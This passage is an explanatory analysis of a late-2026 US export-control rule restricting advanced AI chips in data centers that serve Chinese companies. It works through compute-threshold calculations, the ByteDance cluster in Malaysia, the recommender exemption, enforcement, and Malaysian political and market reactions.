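The other requirement, in the new section 744.24 of the regulations, applies when a supplier has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to computing power above a threshold. As before, a company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. D:5 contains more than 20 countries, but Chinese companies are the only ones known to rent AI chips on this scale.

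Under the rule, a data center in Malaysia or Norway can now need a license because of who its customers are. Some early coverage misdescribed this change. Johnson writes that the rule restricts shipments to data centers in countries under a US arms embargo, but BIS had already restricted those shipments for years.

As under the older rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability. BIS also says data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Under the old rules, a neocloud had to know its own owners but could mostly ignore those of its customers.

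The rule also covers indirect access. If Aolani rented racks to a Singapore reseller, and the reseller rented them to ByteDance, the chips would still need a license once the supplier knew about the arrangement. The rule also covers computing done "for" a Chinese company, which seems to include a contractor that trains a model on ByteDance's behalf and sends it the result. It is less clear how BIS would treat Aolani's Token Factory, which sells a model's output by the token, because a Chinese customer buying tokens uses the chips in a sense but cannot choose what they compute.

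If a neocloud imports 1,000 B200s for a Japanese bank, loses the contract a year later and offers the chips to Alibaba, the change of use now needs its own license, even though the import was lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if they took no part in the original purchase. BIS names the owner or operator of the data center among the parties who may have to apply.

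Suppliers also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into another product. US export rules often exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of controlled American content, but according to Morrison Foerster, companies cannot use this exemption when they know of a forbidden use anywhere in the supply chain.

The two requirements can apply separately or together, as these examples show:

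| New B200s arriving in Malaysia | License because of the country? | License because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company installs them for European customers | No, but the supplier reports | No |
| An American cloud company rents 10,000 to Tencent | No, but the supplier reports | Yes |
| Aolani rents them only to American companies | Yes | No |
| Aolani rents 36,000 to ByteDance | Yes | Yes |

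If ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary bought the chips, the older headquarters test would apply, with its presumption of denial. BIS says it will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient. Under the rules as written, a Chinese company that wants B200s in Malaysia therefore still has a better chance of renting them than of buying them.

The difference may be small in practice. BIS says the restrictions should "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models with American chips, and an official who follows that aim can hardly approve 36,000 B200s for ByteDance's research. Running a model for foreign customers looks easier to approve, but BIS says that both training and running advanced models could help a foreign military or intelligence service.

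Officials could also approve a rental with conditions, perhaps similar to those in BIS's January 2026 policy on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). Under that policy, the recipient must have rigorous procedures for screening remote users, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Officials could easily require similar screening by a neocloud. The shipment limit may be less relevant to a rental, because it was meant to protect American buyers from shortages.

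### How many chips reach the threshold?

The threshold is a total of 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia lists a GB200 NVL72 rack at 720,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, with sparsity. That is 10,000 trillion for each of the 72 chips, and BIS counts only the dense half:

5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP per chip

The version of the B200 in Nvidia's eight-chip HGX server is slightly slower, at 4,500 trillion dense operations, or 36,000 TPP.

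12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

A data center is covered only if its total TPP exceeds the threshold. Four NVL72 racks hold 288 chips and total 11,520,000 TPP, so a neocloud could rent all four to ByteDance without a license under section 744.24. Adding a fifth would put the data center above the threshold. It could have up to 41 of the eight-chip servers without exceeding the threshold. The newer Blackwell Ultra is much faster on 4-bit numbers and has a TPP of roughly 60,000 per chip, so three racks would exceed it.

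An installation of 300 chips is small by industry standards. At 2.1 kilowatts a chip, it draws about 630 kilowatts. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told suppliers to look more closely at sites above 10 megawatts, about 16 times as much.

The reported ByteDance cluster is far above the threshold:

36,000 chips × 40,000 TPP = 1,440,000,000 TPP

1,440,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 120

At the lower figure of 36,000 TPP per chip, it is 108 times the threshold. The 2,304 B200s in Norway that Nscale rented to ByteDance total about seven times the threshold, and the rule covers Norway as well as Malaysia.

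TPP measures speed, so a customer can stay under the threshold and run its chips for as long as it likes. To see how much that allows, take a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model. Suppose that the chips achieve 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers. Four racks would then need about five and a half years:

288 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 operations per second

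10^26 ÷ (5.8 × 10^17) ≈ 174 million seconds

The whole 36,000-chip cluster could do the same work in about 16 days. A company below the threshold can adapt an existing model or run one for a modest number of users, but it can't train a leading model quickly enough to be useful. If the aim is to restrict training, the threshold seems low enough.

A company could try to get around the rule by renting a few racks in each of many places, so BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", including over digital links.

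If ByteDance rented 288 chips from each of ten unconnected neoclouds, it would have to connect the sites to train one model on all 2,880 chips, and the sites would then count as linked. But it could run a separate copy of a finished model at each site without connecting them. The provision should therefore work better against training than against inference. And if ByteDance's own engineers connected the sites, each neocloud would see only its own four racks and might not know about the others.

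The rule is also unclear about whether BIS adds together the computing supplied to different customers. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing supplied to "companies", but its explanation refers to "an entity". A neocloud with five Chinese customers using 100 B200s each exceeds the threshold if BIS counts them together, but is far below it if BIS counts them separately. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests counting them together, and a careful neocloud would assume so. Morrison Foerster treats the threshold and how BIS calculates the total as key subjects for public comment. It also suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

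### What does Aolani have to do?

Any B200s that had not reached Aolani by 19 November now need a license. A conditional 30-day exception covers shipments that were already on their way, but not racks that Aolani had ordered and the manufacturer had not yet sent.

Aolani would need a license for new chips in Malaysia even if it dropped ByteDance completely. The requirement covers Malaysia's share of the 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips Aolani announced in September, which is at most about 12,000. The Philippines is not one of the five newly listed countries, so the country requirement doesn't apply to the chips planned there. Those chips would need a license only if enough of them served Chinese companies.

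Aivres and Nvidia could hardly claim not to know about ByteDance. The Wall Street Journal had named it as the customer eight months before the rule appeared, and Nvidia's spokesperson had answered questions about the report. Aolani's statement that it serves several companies would not help much, because the requirement applies even if ByteDance uses only five of Aolani's racks.

The rule treats chips that were already running on 19 November differently. A data center that was providing a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies by then has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. An application still pending on that date does not allow it to continue.

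Nobody has published how many chips ByteDance was using at Aolani on 19 November. About 300 B200s would have been enough for the deadline to apply, as would 758 of the H100s that Aolani has leased to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani may have owned a few thousand chips by March 2026, so the H100 lease alone could have exceeded the threshold.

The 90 days apply only to a service that had already begun. If Aolani had 100 racks idle or rented to another customer on 19 November and turned them over to ByteDance in December, that would be a change of use, and Aolani would need a license beforehand.

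Aolani could apply for a license, which it might not get, or cut ByteDance back to four racks, less than 1% of the planned cluster. It could also stop serving ByteDance and look for other customers, since the rule doesn't take away chips it lawfully bought.

If it carried on, BIS could restrict its future supplies. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy 22,000 more chips and hopes for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia. A neocloud that has finished growing has less to lose, although it would eventually need to replace chips, which fail regularly.

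The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, which is 29 days before the deadline for existing services. BIS is unlikely to read the comments and revise the rule in that time, so data centers have to apply under a text that may change soon afterwards.

### Could ByteDance use the recommender exemption?

ByteDance is an obvious candidate for the rule's main exemption because TikTok's feed is a recommender system. BIS says the license requirement will not apply to "commercial recommender systems", and gives those of online retailers and social media companies as examples.

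The exemption applies to specific functions rather than to whole companies. BIS justifies it on the grounds that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. By that reasoning, choosing videos for TikTok and ranking products in its shop should qualify, and selecting advertisements probably does too. The chatbot Dola and the video generator Dreamina should not qualify, and neither should training the large models behind them, even if TikTok later offers those models to its users.

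Many systems are hard to place in either category, because recommenders and language models have become more alike. A recommender may use a large model to describe the contents of each video, and the same model could answer questions in a chatbot. Some recommenders are also built from the same kind of neural network as a language model. If ByteDance trained a general-purpose video model and used it first in TikTok's feed, it could argue that the training was part of building a commercial recommender. BIS would have good reason to reject this argument, since accepting it would let a company exempt almost any model by using it in a feed.

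Mixed use of one cluster is likely to cause more trouble. ByteDance might run recommendations on 20,000 chips and train a language model on another 400. The 400 alone exceed the threshold, so a license would be needed even if the other 20,000 were exempt. Since the chips are interchangeable, ByteDance could also move 5,000 of them from recommendations to training overnight.

Aolani would struggle to check how ByteDance uses the chips. It can see how much electricity the racks use and how much data passes between them, and a large training run produces heavy, regular traffic for weeks. But companies also train recommenders on many chips, so this pattern isn't conclusive. Aolani would have to rely largely on ByteDance's assurances, backed by a contract that forbids other uses and perhaps by a right to inspect the software.

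Even read generously, the exemption is a poor fit for the purposes given in the March report, which were research outside China and customer demand worldwide. The second could include recommendations, but neither mentions them specifically. BIS also applies the exemption to the requirement about Chinese customers, not to the one about Malaysia. ByteDance could therefore keep running its recommenders on racks that Aolani already has, but Aolani would need a license to import more.

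### Can BIS enforce the rule?

BIS should be able to find the large clusters. A site with 36,000 chips needs about 76 megawatts of electricity, and its landlord, lenders and server maker all keep records. Journalists learned of the ByteDance plan before most of the chips could have arrived. The rule also covers small installations, such as five racks in a Johor data hall, which are much harder to notice.

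BIS depends heavily on suppliers and neoclouds to identify their customers, which isn't always easy. Outsiders learned that the Singapore company in Nscale's Norwegian contract belonged to ByteDance only when the Financial Times reported it. A neocloud can ask for ownership records before it signs, but a customer can hide its owner by buying through a reseller. The neocloud loses business if it asks too many questions, but it loses its supply of Nvidia chips if BIS decides that its checks were inadequate.

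Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity, the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. BIS's record with Megaspeed somewhat supports the doubt about capacity, since 18 months passed between the first request for Nvidia's sales records and the Entity List rule. The choice of countries is easier to defend because the Megaspeed case involves most of the Southeast Asian countries on the list, although Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain from the known diversion cases.

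Unusually, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, but staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have to answer exporters' questions about terms like "linked data centers." This could slow down both guidance and licenses. However, BIS had reportedly held back Entity List additions for months to avoid tension with Beijing, and it may find it easier to act under a rule that the White House's own security staff helped write. Because applications are reviewed case by case, the White House could also approve rentals as a concession to China without changing the rule.

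Chips may become easier to track. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Such software is more useful against diversion than against unlicensed rentals, because a rack that serves ByteDance through a reseller remains where it is supposed to be.

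BIS also puts pressure on governments. It says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and lists several possible responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

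Malaysia already has a license requirement, so the threat of one is now much weaker there. Import restrictions would hurt far more because they could affect Malaysian exporters unconnected to data centers while the government is negotiating over US tariffs.

It is unclear what a government must do to avoid "tolerating" evasion. Smuggling is the easier case, because Malaysia has its own permit rule and can show that its customs officers enforce it. But renting chips to ByteDance breaks no Malaysian law. If a neocloud in Johor does so without a US license and the Malaysian government takes no action, BIS could call that tolerance, and Malaysia could answer that it has no duty to enforce another country's export controls. BIS would probably punish the neocloud first, since it can do that without starting a trade dispute.

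### The defense bill

Congress may soon go further than BIS. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this a significant endorsement.

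Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to Faisal, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by early December. At the same stage a year earlier, Congress left out a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which Nvidia had lobbied against with support from the White House.

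The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of the three for Malaysia. It would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for other advanced chips. BIS already keeps Blackwell chips out of China, so the sales ban would mainly prevent the president from relaxing that policy.

Faisal writes that the bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers, in language that Senator Dave McCormick supported. Such a law would be harder to undo than the November rule, which a later administration could withdraw as easily as BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. If the law also gave BIS the explicit power over remote access that the 2018 law lacks, BIS could regulate the rentals themselves, including those that use only chips already in Malaysia.

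The Chip Security Act would address diversion by having the Commerce Department require some means of checking where exported chips are. On the day of Scott's endorsement, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged to Scott's committee that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among about four methods, one of which is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, and a reply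 from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay a reply but couldn't speed one up, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Johor unless somebody copies its secret key to a machine there.

Another permitted method is "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random, because a company that knows the date can remove incriminating objects beforehand. This reasoning suits nuclear inspections better than diverted chips, because an inspector in Johor is looking for missing racks, which a company would have to bring back from China to hide the diversion. The greater weakness of periodic visits is the time between them. If the inspector comes once a year, a company can ship its servers away the day after a visit, and nobody will notice until the next one.

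Rehman also criticizes the deadlines, which are longer than those in a May 2025 version. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law takes effect to require the security measures. If Congress passes the package in December 2026, chips exported to Malaysia may not need a location check until December 2027, ten months after Aolani's deadline for its existing service to ByteDance. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, so it would not directly affect Malaysian data centers.

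## How have Malaysia and the data-center companies responded?

The Malaysian government has told data centers to comply with the US rule, while insisting that Chinese companies may keep investing in Malaysia. It also says it can't help enforce the rule until it knows who imports the chips. Bankers and investors had put many data-center loans on hold before BIS published the rule.

### Instructions to data centers

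The government was already changing its position in the week before the rule came out. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the authorities were not investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and had no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By 13 November his ministry, MITI, was checking with customs whether chips had left the country.

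In between, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could matter more than anything the government has done since, because existing chip controls apply only when a chip leaves Malaysia or passes through it.

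BIS released its rule on 16 November. Two days later Johari told Reuters that data centers in Malaysia should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction", AsiaOne reports. But the same day he told Malaysian reporters that he was asking US officials to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties. Those services are the main issue for a neocloud like Aolani, whose business is selling computing to other companies.

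MITI contacted the US Embassy and trade representatives for details. Johari said the ministry would write to all 117 approved data-center projects once the US government had officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Waiting for that letter was risky for operators because the rule took effect on 19 November whether or not Malaysia had received an explanation. Data centers already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have only until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license.

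On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of past shipments under Malaysian law. Officials would check whether companies had re-exported chips brought into or routed through Malaysia and, if so, whether lawfully, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. The review could uncover diversion, but it would not test compliance with the US rule on remote access, because rented chips stay in Malaysia.

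MITI then had MIDA, the investment agency, warn data centers on 24 November about Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it. The US listing restricts what suppliers may send to the seven companies but doesn't stop a Malaysian landlord from leasing them floor space. MIDA's notice, which Tan describes as advice, also recommends against leasing to them. A landlord that follows the advice may have to end a contract early, and could then face a claim from its tenant.

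### Why does Malaysia want a list of importers?

On 1 December Johari told parliament that the United States should give Malaysia a list of the companies and data-center operators importing Nvidia chips, according to The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026). He asked how US officials could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Malaysia would use the list to track shipments in a public registry, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

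Johari has a point, but Malaysia is partly to blame for the missing records. It chose not to require a license for importing AI chips, and Teoh notes that it doesn't make data centers disclose their end users. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November, so MIDA could ask each operator which tenants it has and what chips they run, without help from the United States. Some operators would probably refuse, and the monitoring law would be useful in those cases.

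The US government may not have a complete list to share, because suppliers did not have to apply for licenses for most shipments before 19 November. Nvidia and the server makers have better records of those sales, which is presumably why Johari, the day before he spoke in parliament, urged Nvidia to be more open. From now on, BIS should learn about nearly every lawful shipment through license applications and suppliers' reports. But US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, so officials might have to make an exception to share it with Malaysia.

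A list of importers would help inspectors look for missing chips. It would reveal much less about remote access, since it would include Aolani as an importer but not ByteDance.

### What did Anwar accept?

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also spoke in parliament on 1 December. He said Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said it would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. Anwar had told President Donald Trump the same in Manila, on the sidelines of a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and had also told Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

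The headline of The Straits Times' report on this speech, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), is misleading because the November rule contains no such condition. BIS controls shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and the use of those chips in data centers, whereas Anwar was talking about chips that leave Malaysian factories. These groups hardly overlap, since TSMC makes Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan and Malaysia's chip industry mainly packages and tests other kinds.

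The source of the condition is unclear. Anwar said it was "subject to the existing agreements" and described it as the current state of the negotiations, so he may have meant a term in the trade talks. He had put it differently in an interview that the South China Morning Post published on 24 November, saying it would be "fair" for the United States to forbid an American company in Malaysia to export to China, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026).

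A condition that closes one market to American chip factories in Malaysia would be much milder than one that lets them ship only to the United States. The factories supply customers around the world, and many would have to reorganize their business under the stricter version. The milder version is more plausible as US policy, but the stricter one fits Anwar's comparison in parliament to a Saudi investor who requires oil produced in Malaysia to go to Saudi Arabia for processing. Without a published text, neither version is a reliable guide to what Malaysia has agreed to.

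Anwar's statement and the BIS rule share the idea that a government may attach conditions to its own country's companies and technology. On this view, the United States can tell Nvidia and Aivres whom to supply in Malaysia. Anwar applied the same idea to China, saying that any similar Chinese conditions would be a matter for the companies.

The rule goes further, because it also restricts non-American companies. For example, Aolani, a Singapore company, would need US permission to move a large number of its existing chips in Malaysia from another customer to ByteDance, a Chinese company. Anwar said Malaysia would not agree to conditions beyond the one he had described. On a strict reading, this requirement is such a condition, but his government has told operators to comply.

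The rule leaves Chinese companies free to invest in Malaysia, so it doesn't cross Anwar's other red line. Alibaba can still build a data center in Johor, and could fill it with Huawei chips, although BIS warned in May 2025 that using those chips carries legal risks too. Malaysia can therefore comply with the rule and still say that it welcomes Chinese investors. But investing there is now less useful to many of the Chinese companies, because they came for Nvidia chips.

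### Shares and loans

Malaysian data-center shares began to fall before the rule appeared. In early November, investors started asking which Malaysian companies did business with Megaspeed. YTL Power, which holds the YTL group's data centers, lost RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion), or an eighth of its market value, in the trading week that began on 10 November, Teoh reports. The YTL group is reportedly one of Speedmatrix's landlords. An investment analyst said YTL would be significantly affected if Megaspeed used a meaningful part of its capacity, because YTL might struggle to enforce the contract or find a replacement.

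The rule brought another fall in share prices. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings dropped by as much as 19.35%, to RM2.71, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. That was the day's low, so it may overstate the lasting loss. MN Holdings lays power cables and builds substations rather than renting out chips, so its shares probably fell because investors expected developers to start fewer new sites.

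Lenders had also become cautious. By 13 November, banking executives had told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from the US government. Only a month earlier, seven banks had doubled DayOne's financing in Johor. One investment banker pointed out that strong demand doesn't help a data center that can't import chips, and said that "no lender will touch you" once US authorities open an investigation.

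These are the impressions of a few unnamed bankers, and a delayed loan may still go through. The rule has settled some of what they were waiting to learn, but not whether BIS will grant licenses, which is what a bank most needs to know when lending against a building for a neocloud's chips.

New approvals had slowed even earlier. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-center investment in the first half of 2026 and RM123.5 billion in the first nine months:

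123.5 − 95.8 = RM27.7 billion in the third quarter

Approvals fell about 42% from the quarterly average of RM47.9 billion in the first two quarters. The drop may only reflect the timing of a few very large projects, which can change a quarterly figure a lot. But the slowdown began at least six weeks before the rule, so anyone who later blames the rule for a weak year will have to explain the earlier decline.

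### Which projects are most exposed?

New projects planned for Chinese customers are at greatest risk. The head of Olive Tree Property Consultants told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expected funding problems for projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with US rules.

A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia may never materialize. Since he also thought Chinese clients accounted for about half of the reserved capacity, he seems to assume that nearly all the Chinese demand will disappear and nobody will replace it. This could happen in the worst case, but some Chinese companies will want computing that needs no license, and other customers may take some of the space.

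People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's existing 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity, or about 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh. This is a rough guess because operators don't have to disclose their end users.

Much of that capacity is probably outside the rule. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian data centers also run cloud applications for social media and online shops, and that sites with established clients and a wider range of services may be less affected. Ordinary web servers don't need advanced AI chips, and BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from the requirement about Chinese customers. Neither point helps a landlord whose tenant trains language models for ByteDance.

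Nvidia has its own limit on Chinese business. It requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, Teoh reports. This fits badly with the ByteDance plan. Aolani expects to have a little over 48,000 chips in early 2027:

36,000 ÷ 48,000 = 75%

0.49 × 48,000 ≈ 23,500 chips

If Nvidia's cap applies to the number of chips, ByteDance could use at most about 23,500, roughly a third fewer than the Wall Street Journal reported in March. ByteDance may have taken a smaller cluster than planned, or Nvidia may have introduced the cap after March or may measure it some other way. Nvidia probably did not enforce a cap on revenue in 2025, when a ByteDance subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue.

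Even a neocloud that complies with the cap can need a US license. Renting 23,500 Blackwell chips to Chinese companies would put Aolani at about 78 times the BIS threshold. The cap limits how much a neocloud depends on Chinese customers, but a large enough neocloud can comply and still rent a Chinese company enough chips to train a leading model.

American-owned data centers are in the best position, because the new license requirement for Malaysia doesn't apply to them. Google, which Anwar says has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, may gain customers from the rule. Malaysia could then have as many data centers as it planned, but with more of them owned by American companies.

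### Singapore and China

Singapore has made a complaint similar to Johari's. On 12 November its authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts during a 2025 investigation into Megaspeed and other companies, although US agents and Singaporean officers did inspect Megaspeed together that June. The complaint is harder to dismiss as an excuse now that two governments have said the United States wants their help without sharing enough of what it knows.

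Singapore was also studying the new rule, according to The Straits Times. Singapore has much less room for data centers than Malaysia but is home to many of the companies that use Malaysian ones, including Aolani, DayOne and Megaspeed, so the license requirement for Malaysia affects them directly. Anwar said on 6 December that he had discussed the restrictions with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong during Wong's recent visit to Malaysia, and that the two countries had begun to talk about dealing with them together.

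China's response to Malaysia is known mainly from Anwar, who said in the South China Morning Post interview that China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's relationship or technology arrangements with the United States. His statement is weak evidence of China's response to the rule, which was published on 16 November. Anwar gave the interview before he met President Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen that month, so Chinese officials had little time, if any, to respond.

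Chinese officials may see little reason to press Malaysia. They had already denounced the US chip curbs in July, and Malaysia didn't write the rule and can't repeal it. The Chinese government also wants its companies to buy more Chinese chips, which the rule may encourage. China would have a stronger reason to object if Malaysia began restricting Chinese companies under its own laws.

### What can Malaysia bargain with?

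Malaysia has a lot to lose in a dispute with the United States. The News International puts the two countries' semiconductor trade at RM233 billion (about $57 billion), while Anwar has cited RM100 billion in exports to the United States. The larger figure evidently includes imports, but on either measure the chip industry matters far more to Malaysia than rent from Chinese AI companies. Malaysia is also trying to avoid a higher US tariff, and BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its rule.

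Anwar acknowledged this in parliament, saying Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. On 6 December he told Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah, to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, because tens of thousands of workers could suffer. He called the matter quite worrying but under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

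Anwar seems to be thinking about chip factories, given the number of workers. The ministry counted only 8,435 jobs created by data centers as of November. A rule about AI chips in data centers shouldn't directly eliminate many factory jobs, so his concern makes more sense if he fears further US measures, such as tariffs or limits on what American factories in Malaysia may export.

Malaysia can't simply side with the United States either. China has been its largest trading partner for more than 15 years and was its second-largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, after the United States. Southeast Asia has appealed to technology companies partly because it is willing to do business with both powers (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*). Anwar denies leaning toward China, though he told the South China Morning Post that he generally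 finds it easier to deal with.

Malaysia can offer help with enforcement. Its officers can inspect Johor's data centers at will and stop shipments at Kuala Lumpur's airport, which BIS can't do. In the same interview, Anwar said foreign investors who want the government's help in safeguarding their supply chains should expect to contribute: "You pay." He didn't name a price or say what the money would fund. Charging for inspections would be reasonable, since they cost Malaysia money and mostly serve US policy. But the offer is less valuable than it looks, because a government facing possible trade penalties can hardly threaten to stop enforcing its own permit rule.

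Anwar also hopes that ASEAN will take a common position, and said he might raise the matter with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Four of the five countries on the new US list, all except Brazil, are ASEAN members. They could ask together for faster licenses or a way off the list. But they also compete for data centers, and each could try to get better terms on its own. The Philippines, which isn't on the list, may gain business while its neighbors remain on it.

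## Would cutting off foreign hosting slow Chinese AI?

A complete cutoff would probably delay the next models of Chinese labs that train abroad by several months. It would have less effect on Chinese companies with large stocks of chips at home. As of early December 2026, nobody can measure the effect, because the US rule has been in force for only about two weeks and existing services can run without a license until 17 February 2027. Most forecasts also come from people or companies with a stake in the answer.

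### Why a cutoff should hurt

Renting abroad was the main lawful way for a Chinese company to use the thousands of connected Blackwell chips that frontier training needs. A company that loses its rented cluster has to use fewer chips or switch to Chinese ones.

How many chips are enough depends on how long a lab can wait. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, discusses the roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that the startup INF Tech used in Indonesia. Tan thinks they could adapt a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too strong. If 36,000 chips need 16 days for a run of 10^26 operations, 2,300 chips need:

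16 days × 36,000 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 250 days

A lab could do that, but after eight months its competitors would probably have made further progress. Losing a big cluster should therefore slow a lab down without stopping it.

Chinese chips can't soon replace the computing power that would be lost. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues for keeping the controls. It assumes very high production by Huawei, with 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would shrink relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

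Epoch AI looks further ahead and concentrates on high-bandwidth memory, the main bottleneck. It expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can give Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 = 99

Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

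These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales. A Chinese lab doesn't need a tenth of Nvidia's output to train one good model, so the shortage is more likely to limit how many Chinese labs can compete and how many users they can serve.

Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as one of the easiest ways around the limits on chip exports. American AI developers also have a commercial interest in cutting off that access, since slower Chinese competitors would leave them more of the world market.

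### What does Moonshot expect?

Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. The next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

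The forecast is plausible for a lab that rents abroad to train its models. If computing power alone limited its pace, doubling the interval would mean losing half of that power. But some of the six months must go to preparing data and testing models, which don't depend much on the number of chips, so Moonshot probably expects to lose considerably more than half.

Moonshot's estimate isn't obviously slanted in either direction. The company has some reason to exaggerate, because it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers for supplies and a desperate customer may get more help from Beijing. But it also has investors, who won't welcome news that the next flagship model may be six months late.

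Its main weakness is the condition that Moonshot loses everything, which the rule alone does not require. On the usual schedule, K4 would be due around January 2027, and a data center already serving Moonshot has until mid-February to get a license. Moonshot could therefore finish much of K4's training on chips it already rents, unless its suppliers cut it off early.

How far a longer interval would set Moonshot back also depends on how much each new model improves. If each one still caught up with the best methods of the day, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, a modest loss. If each model improved only as much as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between, because Moonshot can learn from published research but still needs enough computing power to use it.

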